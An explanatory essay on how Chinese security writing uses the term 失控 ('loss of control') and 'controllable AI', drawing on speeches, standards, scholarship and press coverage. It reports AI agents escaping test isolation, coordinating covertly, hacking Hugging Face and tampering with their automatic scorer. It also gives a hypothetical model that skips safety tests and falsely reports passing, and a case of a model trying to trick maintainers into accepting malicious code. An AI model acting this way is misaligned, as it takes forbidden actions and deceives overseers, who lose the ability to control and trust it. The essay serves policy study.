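# Loss of Control and Autonomous AI Risk in Chinese Security Writing

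## What counts as Chinese security writing, and who speaks in it

Chinese security writing on artificial intelligence consists of the speeches, essays, rules, standards and scholarship in which authors in mainland China treat AI as a danger to the state, society or international peace. The authors range from Xi Jinping to doctoral students. In an early official example, from November 2023, the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service, posted an article about AI on the messaging platform WeChat. Cai reported in the South China Morning Post that the ministry's list of dangers included data leaks, cyberattacks and effects on the economy and the military. In September 2026 the minister, Chen Yixin, published a longer list. According to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026), it had six principal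 risks, including a threat to the security of the political regime.

Specialists disagree about whether Chinese writing on AI as a security matter is about AI itself escaping human control or about something else. The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), written after the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, described regulators who care mostly about information security and politically sensitive content. It said proposals about AI moving beyond human control were unlikely to gain traction in Beijing. Two months later, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), by Reuters journalists in The Straits Times, concluded that the Chinese authorities take that possibility seriously enough to plan for it. The disagreement probably comes partly from the evidence each side used. The Reuters journalists relied on a speech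 by Xi and a framework from a standards committee, while the Asia Society drew partly on conversations with people in the field. It therefore matters who is speaking in a Chinese text and on whose behalf.

In the AI safety field, "loss of control" usually has a fairly narrow meaning. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that evades its creators' control and acquires resources on its own to copy itself and amass power. For example, a company might give an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with tools and little supervision) the job of keeping a service running. The agent works out that a shutdown would end the job, copies itself onto rented servers abroad, and keeps running after the engineers order it to stop. Using a chatbot to write scam emails is also harmful, but it isn't loss of control in this sense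 because the chatbot is doing what its user tells it to do.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word 安全 (ānquán) covers both "safety", meaning freedom from accidents, and "security", meaning protection from adversaries, so translators into English have to decide which word to use. On the title page of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), 安全 is "safety" in the name of the document and "security" in the name of the committee, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity. The English translation of China's national security white paper, *新时代的中国国家安全* (2025), uses both words in one sentence, for the "safety" of the people and political "security". Some translators keep both words together, as in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

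安全 can mean either "safety" or "security", so both English translations can mislead. "AI safety" suggests research on keeping advanced systems obedient, and a reader who finds the phrase in a translated Chinese policy document may think a ministry has taken up that cause. The original, 人工智能安全, could equally refer to leaked data, banned content or foreign hackers. "AI security" hides any concern with accidents or with systems that act on their own. In February 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24 top officials, held a study session on building a "safer China". According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the session grouped AI risks with disaster prevention, workplace safety, food and drug safety, and cybersecurity. These topics look unrelated in English, but all of them are 安全 problems in Chinese. A reader can tell which kind of problem AI is only from the hazard the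 author describes.

### Political security first

The doctrine behind most of this writing is the Comprehensive National Security Concept, which Xi introduced in 2014. It is also translated as the "overall national security outlook" and the "comprehensive state security concept". It extends national security well beyond military defence and espionage. CCAS, an Indian research centre, summarised a commentary in the Party journal *Qiushi* that lists twenty fields, from food and finance to the deep sea and the polar regions. AI is nineteenth on the list. Political security ranks highest. Xi called it the "fundamental task" in 2014, and it is the only field with its own chapter in an official study manual, which the Center for Strategic Translation published as *Chapter Six Persevere in Placing Political Security in the Predominant Position*. The manual defines political security as safeguarding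 the Party's ruling position and the institutions of "Socialism with Chinese Characteristics". Greitens (2025), in *Counter-Espionage and State Security*, adds that the concept emphasises links between internal and external threats, above all foreign subversion that could destabilise the country from within.

For an author writing about AI within this doctrine, the first question is whether the technology could weaken Party rule. Zhang and Xu, both university researchers, answer it at length in *人工智能影响政治安全的逻辑及其风险治理*. They worry that AI may estrange some users from mainstream ideology and weaken public identification with the political system. One of their remedies is stronger human gatekeeping over recommendation algorithms, a kind of human control meant to govern the flow of information.

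### From Xi's speeches to the standards committee

Xi's own statements carry the most authority but usually give the least detail. In April 2025 he told the Politburo that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges". Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, reported in *AI Safety in China #20* that this was the first time the Chinese government had used the phrase about AI. It also noted that the official summary was generic and did not mention generative AI or artificial general intelligence. Xi went further at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, calling for measures to "forestall loss of control", in the English wording given in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Officials below Xi will now repeat the phrase, but a speech like this leaves them to work out what it requires.

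A minister's signed essay comes close to state policy, and Chen Yixin's essays matter most here. He writes in *Qiushi*, the Party's official theoretical journal, usually for National Security Education Day on 15 April. He signs as minister and as secretary of the ministry's Party committee, and he runs the agency that will act on what he writes. He rarely invents the phrasing for these essays. Greitens found that the key phrases of his 2024 essay had already appeared in his earlier remarks and had become central to official language on security. In *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development*, Chen (2026) discusses AI as part of great-power competition, which he compares to "close-quarters combat", and points to AI's use in the war between the United States, Israel and Iran.

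His September 2026 essay, this time in a magazine of the internet regulator, deals with AI throughout. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) describes it at length. In that account, he says that hostile forces spread political rumours with generative AI and that foreign intelligence agencies harvest data with web crawlers. He adds that some countries can now use AI to find software flaws and mount sophisticated cyberattacks, and that others block China's access to advanced technology. Nearly every case involves a human adversary using AI or withholding it, and the account mentions no AI system escaping the control of the people running it.

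Even so, a minister speaks mainly for his ministry. During one China Development Forum, while Premier Li Qiang was telling foreign businesses that China was open, the MSS posted a warning about espionage by foreign consultancies. Greitens reads this as either poor coordination or a willingness to contradict other officials in public. The episode is a reason not to treat the security minister's list of AI dangers as the whole government's.

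Rules come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. Zhang and colleagues describe its Interim Measures of August 2023, which are binding on companies. Providers of generative AI that could sway public opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment before release, and must show, among other things, that the models uphold "core socialist values". Binding rules are the best evidence of what the state is willing to impose on companies. The CAC also publishes non-binding material on its website, including signed interpretations by outside experts. The regulator has approved their publication, so they carry some weight as evidence, though less than a rule.

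Standards rank lower still. TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, works under the CAC and issued the AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024, with revisions in 2025 and 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the committee drew up the latest version under CAC guidance, with research institutes and companies. The Framework is nonbinding guidance, but it deserves close reading because the Carnegie Endowment expects it to preview technical standards and possibly regulations, and TC260 has built a draft plan of standards on it. It also matters because, according to *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* in the newsletter Geopolitechs, the CAC has been slow to issue new binding law since its generative AI rules and maintains its influence through the yearly updates.

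### Think tanks, scholars and soldiers

The think tank closest to the security services is the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR). Greitens calls it "MSS-affiliated", while Lau (2025) identifies it as the 11th Bureau of the Ministry of State Security (MSS). It houses the country's leading research centre on Xi's security concept. In December 2024 the head of that centre's office published an essay on AI and national security. According to Concordia AI, the essay covers deepfakes, cyberattacks, unexplainable systems and the danger of China falling behind, but does not explicitly address loss of control. Li (2024), another CICIR author, writes mainly about how the state can build its capacity to protect itself where AI is concerned, in *人工智能与国家安全*. Essays like these are a fair guide to how people near the ministry think, but they do not commit the ministry to any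 position.

University centres can write more freely. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) takes part in unofficial dialogues with foreign institutions. Its experts met in Munich in February 2026 with counterparts from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a collection of papers on the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal groups, came out of those meetings. Centres like CISS write partly for foreign readers, and their choice of topic may reflect what both sides were willing to discuss. Fudan University in Shanghai has an AI governance centre that publishes commentary on relations with Washington.

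A scholar's article is not state policy, even when the state paid for it. Su and Jia (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, warn against modelling the governance of AI on that of nuclear weapons. A note on the first page identifies the article as an interim result of a National Social Science Fund project, thanks the journal's anonymous reviewers, and ends with the customary formula 文责自负, meaning that the authors are responsible for the text. Bylines can also mislead. Weng (2025), in *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, proposes safeguards against an AI "Chernobyl" and gives the Central Party School as an affiliation, but was a doctoral student there. Even a full draft AI law can be a scholars' text. The "Model Law" that researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences keep revising is influential, but no government body has adopted it as its own draft.

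How far such ideas influence policy is in dispute. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* cites the analyst Matt Sheehan for the view that a "world of ideas" outside government inspires and shapes Chinese policy. In the view of Geopolitechs, many of the academic debates on AI have had little effect. The example of Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University, fits either view. In February 2025 Lu argued in *People's Tribune*, a journal under the Party newspaper *People's Daily*, that existential risks from AI belong on the national security agenda. That September TC260 made preventing loss of control one of its governance principles. The sequence alone does not show that Lu's essay contributed to that decision. Publication in a Party outlet shows little more than that editors with political responsibilities found the argument acceptable.

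Military writing has the same split between official statements and individual authors' work. In March 2026, the defence ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, answered a question about the American armed forces by saying that military AI must stay under human direction and that 失控 (shīkòng, "loss of control") must not happen. He was giving the ministry's position. Tencent News carried his remarks in Chinese and English in *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*. An officer who publishes in a military journal, or a professor at the National Defence University, has an institution's standing but does not speak officially for it.

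### What outsiders cannot read

All of this is public text. Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected Chinese and American statements in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* and warned that they could offer no insight into private discussions among policymakers. That gap is large for China because the MSS is among the country's most secretive agencies, and any assessment it has made of the chance of an AI system escaping control is presumably classified. Many journal articles are in subscription databases, where foreign readers may see only the abstract. Greitens also reports that access to data for academic research shrank as the authorities tightened the Counter-Espionage Law.

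The Chinese security writing that reaches English readers is a skewed sample. Wasil and Durgin searched for statements that acknowledge extreme risks, so their collection shows that such statements exist but not how common they are. Much of what English readers know comes from Concordia AI's newsletter, which covers AI safety and so naturally selects passages related to it.

Self-censorship is harder to allow for because it isn't visible in the text. An author who knows that political security ranks first has good reason to put it first, even if they privately fear something else more. Authors may also find it awkward to write that the state could fail to control a technology it is promoting. Since July 2026, they may instead feel pressure to mention loss of control, because Xi has spoken of forestalling it. The phrase is now safe to use and perhaps even expected. If more authors use it from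 now on, the increase will come partly from worry about AI and partly from authors quoting Xi.

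## What the word 失控 means in Chinese texts

失控 (shīkòng) combines 失, "to lose", with the first character of 控制, "control". In everyday Chinese, people use it for a skidding car, a fire, a crowd or a temper. The thing that is out of control is usually the subject of the sentence, and the speaker need not say who controlled it before or whether anyone can regain control. When the defence ministry's spokesman said in March 2026 that 失控 must not happen with military AI, his listeners could not tell from the word alone whether he meant a weapon that malfunctions, a system that defies its operators or a war that escalates out of control.

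### A lawyer's definition

Li Qiang, a military lawyer at the China University of Political Science and Law (not the premier of the same name), tried to settle what 失控 means for AI in CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). He belongs to the Tsinghua centre's working group on AI terms. He dated his Chinese and English entry 28 December 2025, and CISS posted it on its website about three weeks later.

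Li begins by claiming that nobody writing in Chinese has yet defined 失控 for AI. The English half of the entry has the weaker claim that there is "no established definition". This is more accurate, because Li later quotes a Chinese white paper that defines one kind of 失控, the misbehaviour of AI agents. He could not find a general definition.

Li bases his definition of 失控 on the ordinary meaning of control. From a dictionary he takes the idea of mastering a thing so that it stays within bounds. From a 2024 work on command and control technology he takes two requirements: whoever is in control must be able to assess the thing accurately and correct its course. He treats anything short of control as 失控 and identifies two dimensions of it. The first is that the thing, which may be a person or a machine, no longer works according to set rules or people's wishes. The second is that people lose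 the ability to operate and manage it.

He defines an AI system as out of control if it fails on either dimension, meaning that it does not run according to "human-intended objectives" or that people cannot exercise "effective oversight and intervention" over it.

That "or" makes the definition very broad. A chatbot that gets a sum wrong meets the first condition because nobody intended the error, even if its user can close the window. A trading program that makes money too fast for its owners to follow meets the second, even if it is doing exactly what they want. The narrow sense common in the AI safety field requires both conditions, and usually also that the system works against the people trying to stop it. Some Chinese academics have endorsed a warning that uses an even stronger sense. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors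 include Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin and Xue Lan of Tsinghua, warned of an "irreversible loss of human control". Li's definition does not require the loss to be permanent, so a ten-minute lapse would meet it.

Li also does not specify whose intentions count or how much control is enough. A model's developer, its user and the state that regulates them both may want different things from it. A small diagram at the end of the entry relates the level of control, from "loss of control" up to "absolute control", to risk. If control comes in degrees, somebody has to decide the point below which it is lost, and the definition's only guide to that point is the word "effective".

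### Two tests from the law of state responsibility

Li gives "control" more content by drawing on the rules for when a state is responsible for a wrongful act. A state has "overall control" of an armed group if it pays for, trains, equips or supports the group and also organises, coordinates or plans its military actions. "Effective control" concerns particular acts, and in Li's summary it requires proof that the state gave direct orders for them. Li suggests that both tests can be applied by analogy, with "the AI system" replacing the armed group.

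International judges developed these tests for a different purpose, which was to decide whether a fighting force's acts could be attributed to a state. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it did not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States because it lacked proof of effective control over those operations. In 1999 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used the looser test of overall control to decide whether Bosnian Serb forces had acted on behalf of Belgrade. Whether a state could have called the fighters off is a separate question, and the International Court of Justice treated it as one in 2007. It found that Serbia had not controlled the killers at Srebrenica in the sense that attribution requires, but had broken its duty to prevent the genocide because it had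 influence over them and failed to use it.

The gap is wider with machines. Suppose an operator orders an agent to delete a set of files, and the agent then ignores every command to stop. The operator meets the test of effective control because he ordered the deletions, even though nobody can stop them. When a self-driving car brakes for a pedestrian, the passenger fails the test because nobody ordered the car to brake, although it is working properly and the passenger can halt it at any time. The test of overall control has a similar problem, since a company that trains, equips and launches an agent still meets most of that test after it can no longer control the agent.

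The borrowed tests are better suited to deciding who should answer for what a machine did, which is a reasonable concern for a military lawyer. They don't measure whether people can stop the machine, so "effective oversight and intervention" is the more useful standard for 失控 itself.

Of the two tests, Li calls effective control the higher degree of control because it covers particular acts. With AI agents, though, control over each act can be the weaker kind. *China Newsweek*'s *巨头慌了：AI“越狱”，还把隔壁公司给“黑”了* (2026) reports an admission by the American AI company OpenAI that the safety controls of many AI assistants examine one action at a time. A model that works alone for hours or days can take a series of steps that are each allowed but together produce a result the rules forbid, so its supervisors may approve every act and still lose control of the outcome.

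### Four things that get out of control

Chinese texts about AI use 失控 in at least four ways, which can be distinguished by what has got out of control and who used to control it.

The sense of 失控 closest to Western usage is an AI's escape from human control. Li takes his example from the second version of the standards committee's AI Safety Governance Framework, which describes an AI that gathers resources, copies itself and seeks power. The framework's phrase is 脱离人类控制, "break away from human control". In this sense, the party that loses control is humanity in general.

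A less serious sense of 失控 describes an agent's faulty behaviour. Li quotes the term 行为失控, "behavioural loss of control", from a 2025 white paper on the safety governance of AI agents. It means that an agent leaves its preset course, with unpredictable physical consequences, because its objective doesn't match what its designers wanted, it manages its resources badly, or it drifts as it changes over time. Unlike the more serious sense, this definition doesn't require that people be unable to correct the agent, so it includes faults that an engineer can fix by switching the agent off and repairing it. The two senses share a cause, because a badly specified objective is also one of the usual explanations of how an AI might come to resist its makers.

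The third use is 核生化导武器知识、能力失控, loss of control over knowledge and capabilities relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. This phrase also comes from the Framework by way of Li's entry. A model learns basic weapons theory from its training data, a search function helps it find more, and terrorists or extremists use it to design or make weapons. The existing system of controls then fails. The state, or the group of states that restrict such weapons, has lost control of the knowledge, though the model may have done everything its user asked.

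An English-speaking specialist would call that misuse. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, name the abuse of open-source models and the loss of control over AI as two concerns. Chinese also has a word for misuse, 滥用, which appears in the title of the March 2026 CISS collection on terrorists and criminal groups by Lu, Xiao and colleagues. Li wrote that collection's chapter on what a country can do about the problem at home, so within about three months he had used both words for much the same danger. His glossary entry on 失控 also mixes the two ideas in the remedies it takes from the Framework. It lists filters on a model's inputs and outputs, and controls on the final uses of AI "to prevent misuse", alongside the demand that AI always remain under human control.

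Finally, 失控 can describe events. At a forum in Beijing in July 2026, Chen Xiaoping, who heads the robotics laboratory at the University of Science and Technology of China, named 突发事件失控 (emergencies getting out of hand) as a possible cause of public safety disasters. He mentioned it together with failures of intelligent infrastructure. Zhao, Liu and Kong (2026) reported his remarks for China News Service in *人工智能安全风险凸显 业内专家共议“让AI做成好事”*. The word appears twice in this short article. The first use describes OpenAI's models and is the only one about an AI system acting against its operators. In Chen's phrase, the emergency is out of control, and AI need not be doing anything. The escalation of a war, a concern of military authors, would be 失控 of this kind.

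### A terrorist and a car

The senses come apart on cases where an author might reasonably use the word and a reader might reasonably misunderstand it.

If a terrorist asks a model for help with a weapon and gets it, whether this is loss of control under Li's definition depends on whose objectives count. The model did what its user intended, but not what its developer intended, if the developer had trained it to refuse, and certainly not what the state intended. The second condition is equally ambiguous. If the terrorist uses a company's online service, the company can close the account. If the terrorist has downloaded the model and runs it on a private computer, neither the company nor the police can monitor it or intervene. The terrorist can turn it off in both cases, so some people have lost control to others, but the model has not escaped human control.

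A regulator can reasonably call this 失控, because its own controls have failed. But the word covers two hazards whose remedies conflict. Research that makes AI systems more obedient reduces the danger of escape but makes a model more dangerous in the terrorist's hands. A ministry that announces a programme against 失控 could therefore mean either of two opposing policies, and readers need to check which hazard it describes before assuming either one.

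If a self-driving car's software mistakes a white lorry for open sky and the car drives into it, that is 失控 in the everyday sense, which Chinese speakers applied to cars long before cars had software. It also fits the white paper's sense of faulty behaviour with physical consequences. If the driver had time to brake, only the first of Li's conditions holds. If the crash took half a second, the driver could not intervene either, and both conditions hold. Even then, the car has not escaped, because it was not pursuing anything that the driver stood in the way of, and it would have stopped if the driver had reached the pedal. Requiring both conditions therefore narrows Li's definition considerably, but still leaves it broader than the sense that worries people who write about catastrophic risk, which also requires the system to act against human direction.

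### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 gave Chinese writers a real event to describe as 失控. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack software. It had relaxed some of the models' safety restrictions for the test but kept the agents in environments cut off from the internet. Agents escaped these environments and broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models.

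The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, prepared with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to trick the program that scored them. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scoring worked, and less to steal answers. They also found that some agents recognised the attack was outside their assigned task and took part anyway. The investigation was limited mostly to the week from 7 to 13 July, and there was so much material that the investigators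 had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

Chinese reports called the incident 失控 within days. Zhao and colleagues wrote on 26 July that two OpenAI models had 失控 during an internal evaluation. Legal Daily's *OpenAI模型失控敲响网络安全警钟* (2026) called it the company's 首起真实AI技术失控事故, its first real accident involving loss of control over AI technology. The article also used the phrase 评测失控, an evaluation that got out of control. Describing the evaluation, rather than the models, as out of control may lead readers to look for the fault in how OpenAI ran the test instead of in how the models behave.

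The Ministry of State Security used the most dramatic language in *AI开始“自己做决定”，国家安全部发出安全提醒* (2026), a public notice of 5 August. It wrote that an OpenAI model had 失控出逃, lost control and fled. Sinocism, a newsletter on China, published an English version in which the model "went rogue and escaped". "Rogue" suggests bad character, which 失控 does not, although the ministry did personify the AI by opening with an imaginary line in which the AI says it wants to see the outside world.

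Later evidence contradicts some of the ministry's details. The ministry attributed the break-in to one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, searching for a database of test answers. Three weeks later, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the Redwood member of the team, put that model's share of the activity at roughly 5 per cent. An unreleased internal model accounted for most of it.

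The ministry blamed closed models, whose workings companies keep private. It argued that users cannot see what such a model is doing, so when it exceeds its permissions or attacks something, there is no warning and people cannot stop it while it is happening (事中拦不住). That phrase closely matches the second half of Li's definition. The ministry used it to argue against closed American products, and pointed out that the investigators of the attack had to switch to a Chinese open-source model because American ones could not process the malicious material. It advised the public to avoid foreign AI tools of unknown origin, to keep bank and identity numbers out of chatbots, and never to type in state secrets. The ministry used 失控 to mean escape, but this is the same advice it gives against data leaks and spies, and it would not hinder an agent that had left its test environment.

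Still, the notice is evidence that the MSS will describe an AI system acting against its operators as a security problem. By contrast, China Daily's account of the minister's essay from the following month mentioned no such case.

Not everyone in the Chinese press accepted the label. Liu Zhiyuan, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, told *China Newsweek* that, judging by the OpenAI case, people overrate the risk of 失控. He considers AI still a tool and sees the contest as one among people who hold a new capability, rather than between people and AI. The magazine also cited Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, who argued that the models had not truly gone out of control because they had no malice and had chosen something close to cheating to finish the job. Others in the industry attributed the incident to human choice, since OpenAI itself had loosened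 the restrictions. The magazine quoted an opposing view from Marius Hobbhahn, the founder of the safety organisation Apollo Research, who stressed that nobody had intended the attack and that it did harm in the real world.

Woodward's point about malice is true, but it doesn't settle the question, because neither condition in Li's definition mentions malice. The safety field's narrow sense doesn't require it either, since an agent that resists shutdown only to finish its task still counts. The loosened restrictions are a better objection, though only a partial one. OpenAI had made its models more willing to hack, but it had not permitted them to leave their isolated environment, and the isolation was meant to prevent that.

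Li's first condition clearly holds, because the agents were not doing what OpenAI intended, and some of them knew it. The second is harder to judge. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, so it plainly lacked effective oversight at the time. But not knowing about an attack is different from knowing and being unable to act. Afterwards OpenAI "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the main model, according to a company statement that readers quoted in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong. Greenblatt adds that agents rarely seemed to want to deceive humans, and that their attempts to tamper with records were mostly aimed at the automatic scorer.

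On this evidence, the incident was 失控 by Li's definition and a partial escape from human control. The agents left the environment where people had put them and acted against their instructions, but people eventually switched off the main model. It is unclear how far OpenAI could have stopped them sooner, because the outside investigators had no mandate to judge its safeguards and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after the week they examined.

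### Neighbouring phrases

Several other expressions turn up near 失控, and most of them are more exact.

脱离人类控制, "to break away from human control", specifies that humans lose control, and in these texts AI is what breaks away. The phrase cannot cover leaked weapons knowledge or an unruly emergency. The Associated Press used a very similar English phrase in *OpenAI Says Rogue AI Models Broke Free From Human Control* (2026), which begins with an AI system that "breaks free of human control". The verb 脱离 alone does not imply escape from human control. In the white paper's definition of faulty behaviour, an agent 脱离 its preset course, which may only mean that a robot takes a wrong turn. CISS's English text translates 脱离人类控制 as "loss of human control", so readers of the translation will have trouble telling it from 失控.

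争夺控制权 means "to contend for the power of control". The last character, 权, appears in the Chinese words for power, authority and rights, so the struggle is over who is in charge. This is a much stronger claim than 失控, because only something with aims of its own can compete with humanity for authority, while even a car can go out of control. But the phrase describes a contest that people might still win, whereas 失控 describes control that is already lost. In the Framework passage that Li quotes, the contest comes at the end of a chain that includes an AI becoming conscious of itself.

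不可控, "uncontrollable", describes a property of a system, while 失控 describes an event. A system can be 不可控 from the start without ever causing an accident, and one with a working off switch can still 失控 because nobody was watching, which is roughly what happened in July 2026. 可控, the opposite of 不可控, is also used in industrial policy for technology that a country can supply for itself, so an author who calls a foreign chip 不可控 is probably worried about sanctions.

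Journalists and the MSS also described the Hugging Face incident as 越狱, literally a prison break. The usual English translation is "jailbreak", which Sinocism used. In English writing on AI, however, "jailbreak" normally means that a user tricks a model into ignoring its rules, whereas in the Chinese reports the model itself breaks out.

Translators can also blur the meaning of 失控. One measure in Li's entry is to guard strictly against 失控风险, "the risk of loss of control", that threatens the survival and development of humanity. In the English half of the same document, the term becomes "uncontrolled risks", which could mean any risks that nobody has managed yet. The measure's English heading keeps "loss of control", so the wording misleads mainly when someone quotes the line without the heading.

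## "Controllable" AI and AI "under human control"

Chinese officials usually respond to concerns about 失控 ("loss of control") by calling for AI that is 可控 (kěkòng, "controllable"). Xi has called for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI since 2018, and in July 2026 he said that AI must always remain under human control. Some Chinese authors use both phrases to mean that machines must obey people, which is probably how readers from AI safety research will understand them. Others mean that the state must be able to regulate the technology, or that China must be able to supply it without foreign help. English translators tend to write "controllable" for all three meanings.

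### Obedient, regulated or home-made

An AI system obeys its operators if it does what they ask, lets them see what it is doing and stops when they tell it to. The Chinese government asked for this in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023 and which called on developers to make AI more explainable and predictable and to ensure that it always remains under human control. The Xinhua commentary *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (Wei, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) quotes another clause, which asks for steady improvement in the technology's 可控性, "controllability". Here controllability is a property that engineers have to build into the machine, like reliability. Weng, the doctoral student who wrote about an AI "Chernobyl", uses 可控 in much the same way. He wants AI to be 常态可控, controllable in normal operation, and he wants to achieve this through safety thresholds, worst-case planning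 and redundancy.

A state can regulate a technology if it can set rules for the people who build and run it, find out when they break the rules, and punish them. *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳*, a commentary published on *Qiushi*'s website on 19 July 2026, calls for this kind of control. It recommends laws, ethical codes, risk assessment and emergency procedures to make risks controllable, processes traceable and people accountable. The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, provides some of the legal means. Zou Xuegeng (2026), a legal scholar, explains in *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展* that the law commits the state to stronger monitoring and supervision of AI. The law also raises the maximum fine to 10 million yuan for network operators who neglect their security duties with especially serious consequences. In September the Supreme People's Court told judges to consider a system's degree of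 autonomy when they decide who is liable for the harm it does.

自主可控 (zìzhǔ kěkòng), "self-reliant and controllable", is an industrial policy term. *坚持AI自主可控与开放合作并举*, published in the *Economic Daily* on 30 October 2026, opens by arguing that the AI industry has no security while others control its high-end chips and underlying software frameworks. It adds that China cannot stay ahead in AI in isolation either, because so much of the technology is open source. In this phrase, 自主 refers to China's self-reliance, but the word also means "autonomous" and Chinese writers use it for machines that act on their own, so a literal reader could take 自主可控 AI to be AI that is both autonomous and obedient.

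The phrase 安全可控, "safe and controllable" or "secure and controllable", can belong to any of these. In 2014 China's banking regulator set a target for 安全可控 technology to make up about 75 per cent of banks' information technology by 2019, and foreign suppliers feared that the term meant Chinese products. Xi used the phrase in Shanghai in 2026 to introduce his remarks on AI risk.

### A deceptive Chinese model and an obedient one on American chips

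Suppose a company in Hangzhou trains a model on Chinese chips with Chinese software and registers it with the CAC. An engineer asks the model to run a set of safety tests on its own code. The model skips the tests it predicts it will fail and reports that everything passed. This scenario is now plausible. Cao Yuanlong's 2026 *Guangming Daily* article, *当AI开始“越界”，国际社会如何扎紧安全藩篱*, describes 122 test runs by Britain's AI Security Institute on American models. In 10 of them a model exceeded its permissions, and in the worst case it tried to trick the maintainers of a software project into accepting an update so that it could plant malicious code.

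The Hangzhou model is 自主可控, since no foreign government can cut off any part of it. Its operators do not control it in the ordinary sense, because they make decisions based on false reports. Whether the state controls it depends on how far the deception reaches. The CAC knows who the provider is and can fine the company or order it to withdraw the service. But regulators rely on the provider's own tests and records for much of what they know about a model. If the model has falsified those, the company will unknowingly pass the falsehoods on, and the process will no longer be traceable, as the law requires it to be.

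Suppose a hospital in Chengdu runs a diagnostic model on American chips. The model does what the doctors ask, keeps accurate records and stops on command. Its operators control it, and so does the state, because Chinese law binds the hospital and the developer wherever the chips came from. The only standard it fails is 自主可控 ("independent and controllable"), because Washington could block the sale of replacement chips. Chinese officials also worry about remote access. In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia, the American chipmaker, over fears that someone could track its H20 chips or shut them down remotely, which Nvidia denied. A remote off switch would be a fairly strong form of human control over AI, but people in another country would hold it.

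Where a system's parts come from can still affect whether people can control it. Yun Xiaochun, chief scientist of the Zhongguancun Laboratory in Beijing, counts seven kinds of asset in the AI supply chain, including data, software and computing power. He told the *Economic Daily* that the source of any one of them may change how safe the final model is (Yu and Lai, 2026, *人工智能重塑网络安全治理格局*). This is more convincing for data and software, which shape a model's behaviour, than for chips, which mostly determine whether the model runs. Yun wants evidence about the whole chain and readiness to drop a supplier, but he does not require every part to be Chinese.

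Self-reliance does even less to make AI obedient. A ministry could spend its whole "controllable AI" budget on chip factories and meet every target without making the Hangzhou model any less deceptive.

### What Xi has said since 2018

Xi's basic formula dates from a Politburo study session on AI on 31 October 2018. He told the Politburo to assess and prevent the potential risks of AI, protect the people's interests and national security, and ensure that AI is 安全、可靠、可控, "safe, reliable and controllable". He also called for China to keep core AI technology firmly in its own hands. He has made both demands ever since, usually in separate sentences. Xinhua's *人工智能发展的中国之道* (2026) still treats October 2018 as an early landmark in Xi's attention to AI.

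The Initiative of October 2023 introduced the phrase 始终处于人类控制之下, "always under human control". The leadership's language comes closest to that of AI safety researchers in this text, because the government gave the task to developers and paired it with explainability and predictability.

At the April 2025 study session, Xi used 可控 (controllable) in two senses. He wanted a 自主可控 (independent and controllable) system of basic AI hardware and software, built on Chinese advances in high-end chips. He also called for better laws and a system of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. The first demand is about supply and the second is about risk, so an English summary that mentions only "controllable AI" could refer to either. Zhang Xin drew on the session for a *Global Times* essay, *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权*. Zhang lists algorithmic bias, misuse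 of data, privacy leaks, deepfakes, lost jobs and ethical lapses before adding 技术失控 (technology out of control), with a conjunction that means roughly "and even". Zhang then complains about Western countries that block China's access to technology.

Much of what Xi said about risk in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 repeated earlier language. Xinhua's full text of the speech includes "safe, reliable and controllable", which dates from 2018, "always under human control", which dates from 2023, and the monitoring, warning and emergency system, which dates from 2025. The commitment to human control was therefore almost three years old when he gave the speech.

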